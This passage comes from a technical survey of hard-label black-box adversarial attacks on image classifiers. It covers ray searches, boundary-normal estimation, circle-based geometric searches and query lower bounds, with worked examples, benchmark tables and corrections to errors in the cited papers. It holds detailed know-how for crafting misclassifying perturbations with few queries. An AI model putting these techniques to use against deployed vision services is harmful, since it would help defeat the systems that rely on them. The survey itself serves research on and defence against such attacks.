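Six flips find the best of the 16 possible directions. Flipping pixels 3 and 4 together added 12 to the sum through pixel 3 but took away 8 through pixel 4, a loss that the last flip reversed.

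A search on an ImageNet picture never gets down to flipping single values, which would take over 150,000 flips. Working through 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 256 blocks takes 510 flips in total, and each of the smallest blocks still holds 588 values.

### ADBA compares without measuring

RayS measures distances precisely even early on, when they are far above the allowed limit and the search will soon abandon the direction. *ADBA* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, AAAI 2025) instead compares two directions at the same radius. If only one gives a wrong label there, the boundary is closer in that direction, and neither distance needs to be measured.

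ADBA creates two candidate directions by flipping two neighbouring blocks separately, then queries both at the radius recorded for the current direction. If neither candidate gets a wrong label, it keeps the current direction. If both do, it tries a smaller radius, and if neither gets a wrong label there, it tries a radius between the two.

Suppose that in the four-pixel example ADBA has reached (+1, +1, −1, −1) and recorded a radius of 0.4. It then compares flipping pixel 1 with flipping pixel 2. At radius 0.4 the classifier mislabels both candidates, because their distances to the boundary are 0.3 and 0.1. At 0.2 it mislabels only the second. ADBA therefore accepts the flip of pixel 2 and records 0.2, after four queries. Finding each distance to within 0.001 by binary search from 0.4 would take nine queries per candidate.

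ADBA has picked the better candidate, but the direction it replaced had a smaller true distance, 0.06. The method does not detect this because it has established only that the old distance was at most 0.4. In the next comparison it flips pixel 4 and reaches (+1, −1, −1, +1), whose true distance of 0.027 is close to the best possible, 0.023.

Checking the winner against the old direction would prevent such mistakes, but Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in the preprint of *ADBA*, found that on ResNet-50 the check raised the mean number of queries from 769 to 843 and lowered the success rate from 97.9% to 97.1%.

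The choice of radius also affects the number of queries. If each candidate's distance falls below the radius with probability a, independently of the other, the radius separates them with probability 2a(1 − a). This probability is largest, at one half, when the radius is the median of the possible distances. Separating the candidates then takes two attempts on average, or four queries. The variant ADBA-md estimates this median from a fitted distribution. In tests on six networks, it used 3.4 to 3.9 queries per comparison, compared with 4.3 to 4.8 for plain halving.

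The preprint supports its assumption that both candidates' distances follow the same distribution with a statistical test whose p-value was below 0.000001. However, such a small value is evidence that the distributions differ. This problem does not affect the measured query counts.

Wang and colleagues attacked 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet images on ResNet-50, with an l-infinity limit of 0.05 on the 0 to 1 scale and a budget of 10,000 queries.

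| Method | Success rate | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt | 9.2% | 2,097 | 1,387 |
| Sign-OPT | 22.5% | 3,042 | 1,727 |
| HopSkipJumpAttack | 12.7% | 1,220 | 401 |
| RayS | 98.8% | 1,244 | 721 |
| ADBA | 99.1% | 794 | 332 |
| ADBA-md | 99.5% | 686 | 273 |

The query counts evidently exclude failed attacks, which would have raised the means in the first three rows to nearly 10,000. HopSkipJumpAttack's 401 is therefore the median for only the easiest eighth of the images. The norm also favours RayS and ADBA because they search only among l-infinity directions, while Opt's own experiments minimised the l2 norm.

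### DPAttack starts closer and keeps patterns whole

RayS and ADBA start from the all-ones direction, which brightens every pixel regardless of the image. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) constructs a starting direction from the image, without queries. Its method, DPAttack, divides the image into small squares and, as in JPEG compression, rewrites each square as a sum of wave patterns from coarse to fine. It measures how much each pattern varies from square to square and draws random noise with the same variation. It then turns the noise back into pixel values and keeps only their signs.

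The idea is that classifiers are most sensitive to the patterns that vary most in ordinary images. For the transformer ViT-B-32, the correlation between variation and sensitivity was 0.81 in the brightness channel. For ResNet-50, it was 0.03 in that channel but above 0.9 in the two colour channels. The start still worked well on ResNet-50, where its mean l-infinity distance to the boundary was 0.078, compared with 0.354 for ADBA's start and 0.363 for Gaussian noise.

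This start consists of patches within which all values have the same sign. Cutting the image into fixed halves and quarters splits these patches, so a flip changes some values that should change and some that should not, as with pixels 3 and 4 above. DPAttack treats each run of equal signs as one unit and builds blocks from whole units. On ImageNet, this leaves between 6,000 and 20,000 units, depending on the size of the squares, instead of 150,528 values. DPAttack compares flips in pairs, as ADBA does, but also stores successful directions that ADBA would discard.

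The two changes depend on each other. With 500 queries against a vision transformer, ADBA's fixed blocks succeeded on 75.5% of images when starting from all ones and 77.0% when using DPAttack's start. Combining DPAttack's start with whole-pattern blocks raised the rate to 85.5%.

For the main comparison, Liu and colleagues used 200 ImageNet images, ResNet-50 and an l-infinity limit of 0.05. Each cell gives the success rate, then the mean and median number of queries among successes.

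| Budget | RayS | ADBA | DPAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 16.5% (42; 40) | 22.5% (32; 31) | 55.0% (23; 20) |
| 1,000 | 89.5% (312; 226) | 93.5% (163; 97) | 97.5% (131; 36) |
| 3,000 | 97.5% (431; 252) | 99.0% (236; 100) | 100% (180; 39) |

ADBA's median of about 100 is far below the 332 that Wang and colleagues found for the same architecture and limit, so figures from the two tables are not directly comparable. In this test, DPAttack's advantage is largest at small query budgets and shrinks on networks trained to resist perturbations. On one such ImageNet network, with 1,000 queries, DPAttack succeeded on 48.5% of images, ADBA on 45.0% and RayS on 44.5%.

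### What DPAttack's theorems establish

Liu and colleagues also try to explain why searches over signs work. Their first theorem concerns random sign vectors. To find one whose cosine with the gradient is at least ζ, with probability 1 − δ, they state that it is enough to draw

m ≥ −(ln δ) e^(Cdζ²)

vectors, for some constant C of at least 1. For a CIFAR-10 image, with C = 1, ζ = 0.1 and δ = 0.5, this is 0.693 × e^30.72, or about 1.5 × 10¹³ queries. The paper prints the figure as 1.5¹³, which is less than 200. The correct value shows that blind sampling of signs is hopeless, even for small images.

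The theorem also depends on an unstated condition. If the gradient is concentrated in a single pixel value, its cosine with every sign vector is exactly ±1/√d. On CIFAR-10 that is ±0.018, so drawing more vectors will never produce a cosine of 0.1.

The second theorem is closer to what RayS does. It gives a lower bound on how well the final direction d* matches the signs of the gradient ∇L, where L is the classifier's loss:

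sgn(∇L)·d* ≥ (‖∇L‖₁/G_max)(1 − ϖ).

The left side is the number of matching signs minus the number of mismatches. ‖∇L‖₁ is the sum of the absolute gradient entries, G_max is an upper limit on any one of them, and ϖ is the accumulated error from choosing the wrong blocks. If all entries are equally large and ϖ is zero, the bound guarantees a perfect match. If a few entries dominate, it guarantees much less, and once ϖ reaches 1 it guarantees nothing. The theorem does not give the number of queries needed to keep ϖ small.

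The other three theorems compare DPAttack with its predecessors:

- **Starting direction:** it agrees with the gradient's signs more often than chance, provided the assumed link between image frequencies and sensitivity is strong enough.
- **Agreement per query:** whole-pattern blocks give at least as much expected agreement as fixed halving after any number of queries, if the gradient's signs form coherent patches and the start already agrees with them slightly.
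- **Total queries:** for a patch of |B| values, fixed halving needs on the order of at least log₂(d/|B|) queries. Whole-pattern search needs on the order of at most the number of the start's runs that overlap the patch.

For a patch of one value on ImageNet, the logarithm is about 17. Liu and colleagues found that the largest gradient entries have patches of about one value in convolutional networks and two in transformers. Halving therefore seems to need many queries, but such small patches also weaken the assumption of coherent patches. DPAttack's units average 7 to 25 values, so it cannot set each value's sign separately. It still succeeds because an attack does not need every sign to be right. Earlier work that Liu and colleagues cite found that the right signs for the top 20 to 30% of gradient entries were enough for success rates above 70%.

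### GuidedRay searches for a way into the target class

In a targeted search, most sign directions never reach the required label, so they give no distance to shorten. GuidedRay, which Yuan and colleagues published in September 2026, is mainly designed to find a first usable direction. It takes a picture from the target class and adds noise to it, rotates it, crops it or changes its colours. The signs of the difference between the altered picture and x give a direction. GuidedRay queries one point along it, at the same Euclidean distance from x as the altered picture. If the label is t, it accepts the direction and refines it with RayS's block flips. Otherwise it tries another alteration.

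The single query can reject a good direction that enters the target region at a different distance. Yuan and colleagues report that it accepts 47.2% of directions on ImageNet, which is hard to reconcile with the 10.1% that reached the target when they scanned 200 distances along each ray. The scan clipped pixel values to between 0 and 1, but the single-query formula does not, which may explain some of the gap.

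On 1,000 images per dataset, with a budget of 5,000 queries, the results were as follows.

| Dataset and target | l-infinity limit | Method | Success rate | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 0.03 | RayS | 38.9% | 1,664 | 1,302 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 0.03 | GuidedRay | 81.0% | 1,628 | 1,300 |
| ImageNet, DenseNet-121 | 0.2 | RayS | 0% | None | None |
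| ImageNet, DenseNet-121 | 0.2 | HopSkipJumpAttack | 35.5% | 1,654 | 994 |
| ImageNet, DenseNet-121 | 0.2 | GuidedRay | 40.2% | 1,169 | 645 |

The ImageNet limit allows changes of 51 steps out of 255, four times the limit in the ADBA and DPAttack tests. Even so, most targeted attacks failed at the first stage, which is finding a direction into the target class. With 10,000 queries for this stage alone, GuidedRay found a direction for 42.0% of the ImageNet images. Using 30 pictures of the target class instead of one raised the success rate at 5,000 queries from 40.2% to 77.4%. In untargeted attacks on ImageNet, where almost any direction leads to some wrong label, GuidedRay and RayS had nearly equal success rates of 93.9% and 93.4%.

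## How do assumptions about the boundary's shape reduce the query count?

HopSkipJumpAttack and the ray searches assume little about the boundary beyond some smoothness. A search can use fewer queries if it also assumes that the boundary is nearly flat close to the image, or that coarse patterns are enough to cross it. If the assumption is wrong, the search may return a perturbation that is larger than necessary or never reach another class.

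### A nearly flat boundary

Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *GeoDA*, treat the boundary near the image as a hyperplane, the many-dimensional counterpart of the straight line in the toy classifier. If x_B is a known boundary point and w is the normal vector, the task is to find the smallest v for which

w·(x + v − x_B) = 0.

The smallest perturbation that reaches the boundary is a step along w for the l2 norm and along the signs of w's entries for the l-infinity norm. In both cases the searcher only needs the direction of w, because a line search then finds the length of the step.

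GeoDA estimates w with the same signed average of random probes as HopSkipJumpAttack. HopSkipJumpAttack then steps from the current boundary point, whereas GeoDA returns to x and moves along the estimated normal until the label changes. That crossing becomes the next boundary point, and further rounds correct for any curvature. In the earlier toy example, four probes gave an estimate about 10 degrees off the true normal. With that estimate, one round of GeoDA finds a boundary point 0.61 from x, and one round of HopSkipJumpAttack finds one 0.64 from x. The shortest distance is 0.6.

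Rahmati and colleagues also work out how to divide a fixed budget among the rounds. The error of a normal estimate falls like 1/√N with N probes. If each round multiplies the remaining excess distance by λ, later rounds shrink an early error many times over, but nothing corrects an error in the last round. Minimising the total error gives

N_{t+1} / N_t ≈ λ^(−2/3).

With λ = 0.6, GeoDA uses 41% more probes in each round than in the one before. Starting from 70 probes, it uses up 20,000 queries in 14 rounds, whereas HopSkipJumpAttack spreads the same number over 42 rounds. GeoDA is also faster because there are fewer batches to wait for.

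The convergence theorem assumes exact normals and a boundary whose radius of curvature R is larger than r, the shortest distance from the image. The distance then converges to r, and the excess shrinks by a constant factor per round. On a circular boundary, each round multiplies the angle between the search direction and the best direction by about r/R. The excess distance grows with the square of this angle, so the factor is (r/R)². (The appendix prints a smaller factor, because it combines a formula for an image inside the circle with one for an image outside it.)

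If R is ten times r, the factor is 0.01, and one or two rounds would be enough. Rahmati and colleagues chose λ = 0.6 by trying different values on ten images. Real searches evidently converge much more slowly than the theorem implies, probably because the estimated normals are far from exact. The proof also applies only to a boundary that is a single arc, so it does not rule out the search getting stuck at the far wall of a corridor.

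On 350 ImageNet images with ResNet-50, GeoDA's median l2 distance was 11.76 after 1,000 queries and 1.06 after 20,000. HopSkipJumpAttack's was 14.56 and 1.85.

### A smaller space of directions

Estimates of the boundary's normal are poor because an ImageNet picture has so many dimensions. In *QEBA*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2020) therefore draw the probes from a smaller space. They choose k patterns, each the size of the picture and all at right angles to one another, and make these the columns of a matrix W. For each probe, they draw a random vector v of k numbers and add a small multiple of Wv to the boundary point. The rest of the method follows HopSkipJumpAttack.

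For very short probes at right angles to one another, Li and colleagues prove that the expected cosine between the estimate and the true normal is

cρ√(B/k),

where B is the number of probes and c is about 0.8 in high dimensions. The number ρ is the length of the part of the normal that lies in the chosen space, as a share of the normal's full length. In the full space of an ImageNet picture, ρ is 1 and k is 150,528, so 100 probes give a cosine of about 0.02. Li and colleagues measured a ρ of 0.5 for a space of 9,408 dimensions, a sixteenth of the full number. The formula then gives 0.04, although the paper prints 0.06.

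Since the cosine grows with the square root of B, doubling the cosine in the full space would take four times as many probes. In general, the smaller space reduces the number of probes by a factor of ρ²d/k. For a randomly chosen space, ρ is about √(k/d) and this factor is about 1, so the reduction comes entirely from guessing correctly where the normal lies.

QEBA has three ways to guess which perturbations to try. One enlarges small random images, another uses only low image frequencies, and the third uses the main components of gradients from five surrogate models. Li and colleagues tested them on 50 pairs of ImageNet images in targeted attacks on ResNet-18. After 10,000 queries, HopSkipJumpAttack had brought the l2 distance below about 12.3 for 50% of the pairs, while the three versions of QEBA had done so for 74 to 76%. The surrogate gradients worked no better than the two simpler methods.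 Li and colleagues suspect that they had too few gradients to find the right components.

They also attacked two online face services, where probes must still work after their pixel values are rounded to whole numbers. They rounded each probe before sending it and used the rounded change when computing the average, so the estimate matched what the service had received.

Searching a smaller space leads to a larger final perturbation. If the search can only move within the space, its best direction has a cosine of ρ with the boundary's normal. On a flat boundary, the crossing in that direction is 1/ρ times as far away as the nearest boundary point. With ρ = 0.5, the perturbation is at least twice as large as necessary. If the normal is perpendicular to the space, no direction within the space reaches the boundary.

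*CGBA* (Reza, Rahmati and colleagues, 2023) measured this trade-off with its own method, which also estimates normals. The table gives the l2 distances for untargeted attacks on 100 ImageNet images, with probes restricted to low frequencies.

| Dimensions k | 1,000 queries | 2,500 queries | 5,000 queries | 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 84,672 | 10.49 | 4.09 | 2.07 | 1.19 |
| 37,632 | 7.02 | 3.06 | 1.59 | 0.96 |
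| 9,408 | 5.29 | 2.42 | 1.49 | 0.88 |
| 2,352 | 4.72 | 2.35 | 1.43 | 1.05 |
| About 1,000 | 4.81 | 2.39 | 1.65 | 1.41 |

With 1,000 queries, searching the smallest space finds a boundary point less than half as far from the image as searching the largest does, but with 10,000 queries the smallest space gives the worst result of the five.

The type of pattern matters too. In *SurFree*, Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2020) drew random directions from several spaces and compared the mean l2 distances after 1,000 queries. The mean was 17.20 with unrestricted pixel values, 15.35 with half of the whole picture's frequencies, and 21.23 with only a quarter of them. When the frequencies were taken within blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, as in JPEG, the mean was 10.69 with half of them and 9.93 with a quarter.

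### Budgets under 1,000 queries

If the search space is small enough, a searcher can use Bayesian optimisation, a general method for problems in which each trial takes a lot of time or resources. It fits a statistical model to the trials so far. The model predicts the value at any untried point and estimates the uncertainty of that prediction, and the method uses both to choose the next trial.

*Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Shukla, Sahu and colleagues, 2021) searches spaces with far fewer dimensions than the image, such as three colour channels of 18 by 18 values, or 972 numbers. Every trial is a perturbation within the allowed norm, so the search never has to shrink a large one, and it stops at the first that changes the label. A trial scores 0 if it succeeds and −1 if it fails, so every score before the search ends is −1, which doesn't show how close the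 trial came. The search can still avoid points near earlier failures and spread the trials out.

Shukla and colleagues compared methods on ResNet-50 with a budget of 1,000 queries and an l2 limit of 20. Their Bayesian optimisation method succeeded on 66.7% of ImageNet images, Sign-OPT on 43.5% and HopSkipJumpAttack on 28.4%. Much of this lead comes from searching a smaller, low-frequency space. Sign-OPT rose to 56.0% when they restricted it to low frequencies as well, and Bayesian optimisation fell to 33.3% when random vectors replaced the low-frequency patterns.

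Its successful attacks took 55 queries on average, so at most a tenth of them needed more than 550, and the later part of the query budget evidently added little. The limit is also loose, since a perturbation with an l2 norm of 20, spread evenly, changes each pixel value by about 13 out of 255. At a limit of 5, the success rate was 20.1%, compared with 13.7% for Sign-OPT.

### Adding a surrogate model's direction

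A surrogate model can suggest one particular direction to favour. In GeoDA, the searcher computes the normal vector g for the same image on the surrogate and draws the probes from a normal distribution with covariance

Σ = βI + (1 − β)gg^T.

At β = 1 the probes ignore the surrogate. As β falls, they vary as much as before along g but less in every other direction. The average signed probe then points along

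βw + (1 − β)(g·w)g.

The labels still come from the target, so they determine how much g contributes. The second term vanishes if g is at right angles to the true normal w, since g·w is zero, and reverses g if it points the wrong way, since g·w is negative. A useless g still wastes queries, because the probes explore other directions less. Rahmati and colleagues took g from ResNet-34 when attacking ResNet-50 and found that it improved the normal estimates significantly. The two networks have closely related designs, so this is a favourable case.

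### A circle through the image and a boundary point

Flatness also lets a search find a closer boundary point without estimating the normal. SurFree (Maho et al.) takes a boundary point x_b and a random direction, which together with x define a plane. In this plane, it draws the circle whose diameter runs from x to x_b.

By Thales's theorem, the lines from any point on this circle to x and x_b, the ends of a diameter, meet at a right angle. So if the boundary crosses the plane in a straight line through x_b, the point on that line nearest to x lies on the circle. Every point on the circle other than x_b is closer to x than x_b is. Along the arc from x_b to x that contains the nearest point, the label changes exactly once, at that point, so a binary search can find it.

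In the toy classifier f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 10, let x be (1, 1) and x_b be (2, 1). The circle has centre (1.5, 1) and radius 0.5. A ray from x at angle θ to the horizontal meets the circle at distance cos θ from x. The search starts with x_b at 0 degrees, which has label B, and x at 90 degrees, which has label A.

| Angle | Point on the circle | Distance from x | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45° | (1.500, 1.500) | 0.707 | B |
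| 67.5° | (1.146, 1.354) | 0.383 | A |
| 56.25° | (1.309, 1.462) | 0.556 | A |
| 50.63° | (1.402, 1.490) | 0.634 | B |
| 53.44° | (1.355, 1.478) | 0.596 | A |

Five queries reduce the distance from 1 to 0.634. The exact answer is a distance of 0.6, at an angle of 53.13 degrees. Turning downwards would have produced only label A, so SurFree must first find the correct side. It tries angles such as +30, −30, +20 and −20 degrees, and if none works, it draws a new direction.

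The example is unusually easy because the plane is the whole space. A random plane through an ImageNet picture contains only a small component of the boundary's normal, so each turn brings only a small gain. SurFree makes up for this by trying many planes, using few queries on each. It draws their directions from coarse patterns and makes each direction orthogonal to up to 100 earlier ones.

Maho and colleagues tested this trade-off on 350 ImageNet images with ResNet-18. After 500 queries, SurFree had reached an l2 distance of at most 10 for 44% of images, compared with 32% for QEBA, 25% for GeoDA and 13% for HopSkipJumpAttack. QEBA caught up at around 3,750 queries, and after 10,000 its mean distance was 2.09, compared with 2.72 for SurFree. Spending queries on normal estimates was worthwhile only in longer searches.

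CGBA, by Reza and colleagues, searches the same kind of circle but uses queries to choose the plane. It estimates the boundary's normal at x_b and takes the plane containing this estimate and the line from x to x_b. The search can then benefit from even a poor estimate without depending on it.

CGBA adds each new estimate to the progress of earlier rounds, whereas GeoDA starts again from x and follows the new estimate alone. Suppose the boundary is flat and its nearest point is at distance D from x. The old direction, from x to x_b, has a cosine of 0.3 with the true normal, so the old boundary point is at D/0.3, or 3.3D. The new estimate is at right angles to the old direction and has a cosine of 0.1 with the normal. GeoDA would therefore cross the boundary at D/0.1, or 10D. The best direction in CGBA's plane has a cosine of √(0.3² + 0.1²) = 0.316 and crosses at 3.2D.

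Tangent Attack, from *Finding Optimal Tangent Points for Reducing Distortions of Hard-label Attacks* (2021), uses plane geometry to change the step in HopSkipJumpAttack. Steps of a given length from the boundary point into the misclassified side end on a semicircle, and the attack picks the endpoint where a line from x is tangent to that semicircle. If the boundary is flat, this endpoint leads back to the boundary point closest to x that a step of that length can reach. In the toy example, a step of length 0.5 from (2, 1) along the true normal leads back to a boundary point at distance 0.74 from x, while the tangent step leads to one at 0.65.

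*Triangle Attack* (2021) uses the fact that the longer side of a triangle faces the larger angle. Two corners of its triangle are x and the current misclassified point. The method picks the third corner in a random plane so that the angle there is larger than the angle at the current point. This guarantees that the new corner is closer to x than the current point is. The method adjusts the angles until the classifier mislabels the new corner.

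Reza and colleagues ran all of these methods except QEBA on 1,000 ImageNet images with ResNet-50. The table gives median l2 distances for untargeted attacks.

| Method | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJumpAttack | 13.42 | 3.76 | 1.79 |
| Tangent Attack | 13.98 | 3.77 | 1.70 |
| GeoDA | 8.41 | 3.54 | 2.20 |
| Triangle Attack | 6.26 | 5.39 | 4.73 |
| SurFree | 8.44 | 2.65 | 0.97 |
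| CGBA | 6.03 | 1.44 | 0.59 |

The tangent step made almost no difference. Triangle Attack was nearly the best at 1,000 queries but hardly improved after that. HopSkipJumpAttack and Tangent Attack searched all pixel values, while the others searched only low frequencies, so part of the gap between the two groups comes from the smaller search space. That does not explain CGBA's lead over SurFree and GeoDA, since all three searched low frequencies.

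### When the boundary bends sharply

Reza and colleagues plotted the boundary in the plane CGBA searches for five untargeted and five targeted attacks. The boundary was nearly flat in the untargeted attacks, but in the targeted ones it bent sharply around a narrow region with the required label. A circle starting at x_b soon leaves such a region, so a search along it ends close to where it began.

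The variant CGBA-H first looks for any point on the circle that is inside the region. It starts with half the angle between the old direction and the estimated normal and keeps halving it until the label is right. It then runs a binary search straight towards x. In targeted attacks on ResNet-50, its median distance after 1,000 queries was 56.01, compared with 78.99 for CGBA. After 20,000 queries, the distances were 4.03 for CGBA-H and 5.38 for CGBA. Starting from the best of 50 pictures from the target class, instead of using just one, reduced the initial distance of about 85 by more than 30 and took about 110 extra queries.

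Latent Geometric Chords (LGC; Khine et al., 2026) runs CGBA's circle search in an autoencoder's compressed code. To make each query image, it decodes both the changed code and the original code, subtracts the second decoded image from the first, and adds the difference to the original image. Autoencoders never rebuild an image perfectly, and the subtraction cancels the errors that both decoded images share.

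Khine and colleagues say that this doubles the dimension of the search space, from k to as much as 2k. Their theorem gives only an upper limit for differences between any two rebuilt images. In a search on a single image, one of the two is fixed, so the possible differences still have at most k dimensions.

They tested the method on 200 ImageNet images, or pairs of images, per network. These are the median l2 distances (ViT is a vision transformer).

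| Network and aim | Queries | HopSkipJumpAttack | CGBA | LGC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, untargeted | 1,000 | 23.9 | 19.9 | 4.5 |
| ResNet-50, untargeted | 10,000 | 3.4 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| ViT, untargeted | 1,000 | 24.3 | 10.1 | 8.9 |
| ViT, untargeted | 10,000 | 3.7 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| ResNet-50, targeted | 10,000 | 18.2 | 74.1 | 11.2 |
| ViT, targeted | 10,000 | 9.4 | 8.3 | 5.6 |

On the transformer, LGC started ahead in untargeted attacks but ended up twice as far from the image as CGBA, the same pattern as with a small set of frequencies. Khine and colleagues also designed a variant for sharply bent boundaries, LGC-H, which halves angles as CGBA-H does. But plain LGC did better in the targeted attacks on ResNet-50, with a median of 11.2 after 10,000 queries, compared with 19.8 for LGC-H. Sharp bends may matter less in the autoencoder's code than among pixel values.

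### Why results from different papers cannot be ranked

Four papers report the median l2 distance of HopSkipJumpAttack on ResNet-50 after 1,000 queries in untargeted attacks on ImageNet. The distance is 9.75 in Chen et al., 13.42 in Reza et al., 14.56 in Rahmati et al. and 23.87 in Khine et al. The largest figure is about two and a half times the smallest, even though the method, network design, norm and query budget are the same. Many of the improvements reported for new methods are smaller than this difference.

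The papers used different images, and may have used different starting points, trained weights and versions of the code. CGBA's results vary even more. Its median after 1,000 untargeted queries on ResNet-50 was 6.03 in its own paper and 19.86 in the 2026 test, although both used the same main settings. In targeted attacks with 10,000 queries, CGBA's medians were 17.26 and 74.10, while HopSkipJumpAttack's were much closer, at 17.68 and 18.18. CGBA may therefore have performed worse than usual in the 2026 test, which would exaggerate LGC's lead on ResNet-50.

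## How few queries could be enough?

A label-only search must find a point on the boundary, estimate the normal vector there, and use both to construct a small perturbation. The searches described so far use only whether a label is wrong (or, in a targeted attack, whether it matches the target). Since each query has two possible answers, it yields at most one bit of information, so q queries can distinguish at most 2^q possibilities.

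Even on ImageNet, 26 queries are enough to find a boundary point, because binary search only has to find a single number, the position of the boundary along a line. Chen and colleagues write that the number of queries depends only logarithmically on the dimension d, but this is true only of their binary search. A vector normal to the boundary has d entries, which is 150,528 for an ImageNet picture. If the signs of those entries are unrelated to one another, learning them takes about 150,000 labels, even without learning the entries' sizes.

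### What a batch of labels reveals about the normal

HopSkipJumpAttack estimates the normal by averaging B random probes of length 1, after reversing those that keep the original label. Suppose the boundary is flat, the probes start exactly on it and every label is correct. Each probe is then the sum of a part along the normal and a part parallel to the boundary.

- **Along the normal:** after the reversals, every probe contributes a positive amount, which averages √(2/(πd)) in high dimensions. Together the B probes contribute B√(2/(πd)).
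- **Parallel to the boundary:** this part has a length of almost 1 and a random direction. B such vectors largely cancel and leave a sum of length about √B.

Dividing the second total by the first gives the tangent of the angle between the estimate and the true normal, √(πd/(2B)). The cosine is therefore

cos ≈ 1/√(1 + πd/(2B)).

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues derive a more general version of this formula for PopSkipJump. With B = 100, the size of HopSkipJumpAttack's first batch, the cosine between the estimated and true normals is about 0.14 on CIFAR-10 and 0.02 on ImageNet. These are angles of 82 and 89 degrees, so the ImageNet estimate is almost perpendicular to the true normal. Reaching a cosine of 0.5 takes about 1,600 labels on CIFAR-10 and 79,000 on ImageNet.

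The general version also covers probes that start slightly off the boundary. If the starting point's distance from the boundary equals the distance a probe typically moves towards or away from it, reaching the same cosine takes 2.7 times as many probes. If the starting point is twice that far away, it takes 55 times as many. A few extra queries on the binary search can therefore greatly reduce the number of probes needed. The paper's formula for this case multiplies two quantities where it should divide one by the other, so both figures here use the corrected form.

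### Why a poor estimate still helps

An estimate at 89 degrees to the normal is still far better than a random direction. If a flat boundary is at distance D from an ImageNet picture, a typical random direction that points towards the boundary crosses it at about 390D. The estimate from 100 labels crosses it at about 49D. If the attacker can tolerate a perturbation 50 times the smallest one, a single batch may be enough.

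Later batches of queries shorten the distance to the boundary by less. In the earlier comparison of CGBA with GeoDA, the old direction had a cosine of 0.3, which put the boundary point at 3.33D, and a new estimate with a cosine of 0.1 shortened that distance by about 5%. An estimate from 100 labels on ImageNet, with a cosine of 0.02, would shorten it by 0.2% at best.

The step must also be short. In this example, a step as long as the current distance to the image would move the next boundary point out to 4.4D, and only steps shorter than about 12% of that distance help. Even the largest batch in a HopSkipJumpAttack run of 20,000 queries on ImageNet has only about 650 probes and an expected cosine of 0.05. The attack still makes progress over many such estimates. In tests by Chen and colleagues, the median distance fell more than tenfold between 1,000 and 20,000 queries.

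### The minimum when every normal is equally likely

Could a cleverer search get much more out of the same labels? A counting argument limits what is possible. Suppose that the boundary is flat and its normal is equally likely to point in any direction. A search with q two-way answers can end in at most 2^q different outputs. Each output is good enough only for normals inside a cone around it, and a cone of cosine c contains at most a share ½(1 − c²)^((d−1)/2) of all directions. For the search to succeed two times in three, the cones must cover two thirds of all directions, which requires roughly

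q ≥ (d/2) log₂(1/(1 − c²)).

This limit also applies to finding a small perturbation. On a flat boundary, a misclassified point at most k times as far from the input as the nearest one must lie in a direction whose cosine with the normal is at least 1/k. A ray search or a circle search on this boundary therefore needs the same minimum number of queries, even if it never estimates a normal.

The table compares the minimum with the number of labels that averaging random probes needs, according to the alignment formula.

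| Cosine | Distance, as a multiple of the shortest | CIFAR-10, minimum | CIFAR-10, averaging | ImageNet, minimum | ImageNet, averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 22 | 49 | 1,100 | 2,400 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 90 | 200 | 4,400 | 9,900 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 640 | 1,600 | 31,000 | 79,000 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 3,700 | 21,000 | 180,000 | 1,000,000 |

At low accuracy, averaging needs only a little over twice the minimum number of queries, so little improvement is possible without prior information about the normal's likely direction. At high accuracy, averaging is further from the minimum, and a different method does better.

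### Comparing two values

Tao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Testing and Estimation by Comparisons*, study algorithms that learn about a smooth function of d variables only by asking which of two points gives the larger value. They prove that estimating the gradient's direction to within ε takes on the order of d log(1/ε) comparisons, and that no non-quantum algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The error ε is the Euclidean distance between the estimated and true directions, both scaled to length 1.

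Comparing f at two points can give more information than their labels. In the toy classifier f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 10, the points (1, 1) and (1.5, 1) both have label A, but a comparison would show that f is larger at the second point. When a boundary point is compared with a nearby point, the nearby point's label gives the same information, because f is zero on the boundary and the label shows whether f is larger or smaller than zero. The lower bound also applies to labels, because its proof counts possible answers and uses linear functions.

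The method of Tao and colleagues starts with d probes at right angles to one another and reverses those that point downhill. Their average has a cosine of about 0.8 with the gradient, compared with 0.62 for d independent random probes. The method then takes this rough estimate as the first axis and uses binary search to find the size of the gradient's component along every other axis relative to the first.

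In the toy example, the normal is proportional to (3, 4), so the ratio of its second entry to its first is 4/3. To search for this ratio, the searcher starts at the boundary point (2, 1) and takes a step of 0.1 times (β, −1). The step ends on the B side if β is above the ratio and on the A side if β is below it.

| β | Point queried | Label | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2.1, 0.9) | A | The ratio is above 1 |
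| 2 | (2.2, 0.9) | B | The ratio is below 2 |
| 1.5 | (2.15, 0.9) | B | The ratio is below 1.5 |
| 1.25 | (2.125, 0.9) | A | The ratio is above 1.25 |

The midpoint, 1.375, gives a direction less than one degree from the true normal. The four probes in the earlier HopSkipJumpAttack example left an error of about 10 degrees.

Tao and colleagues tested the method on mathematical functions with up to 100 dimensions. In 100 dimensions, it used 1,321 comparisons on average to reach an error of at most 0.01. Averaging random probes would take about 1.6 million, according to the alignment formula. But an attacker rarely needs such accuracy, and the method needs at least one query per dimension to start. For an ImageNet picture, that already far exceeds the usual query budgets. The method also relies on very short steps, which a service that rounds pixel values would erase.

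Checking a guessed direction takes far fewer comparisons than finding one from scratch. Tao and colleagues prove that a randomised test can decide whether a guess is within ε of the gradient or more than 2ε away, using a number of comparisons that does not depend on the dimension d. The test tries random directions at right angles to the guess, each tilted slightly away from it, and counts how often the function falls. This happens at least 80% of the time if the guess is close, and at most 77.5% if it is far off. Because these percentages are so similar, the test needs 3,516 comparisons to be right two times in three. That is far fewer than the 150,528 dimensions of an ImageNet picture, but well above a limit of 1,000 queries. A test without randomness needs at least d − 1 comparisons.

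### When only a few entries matter

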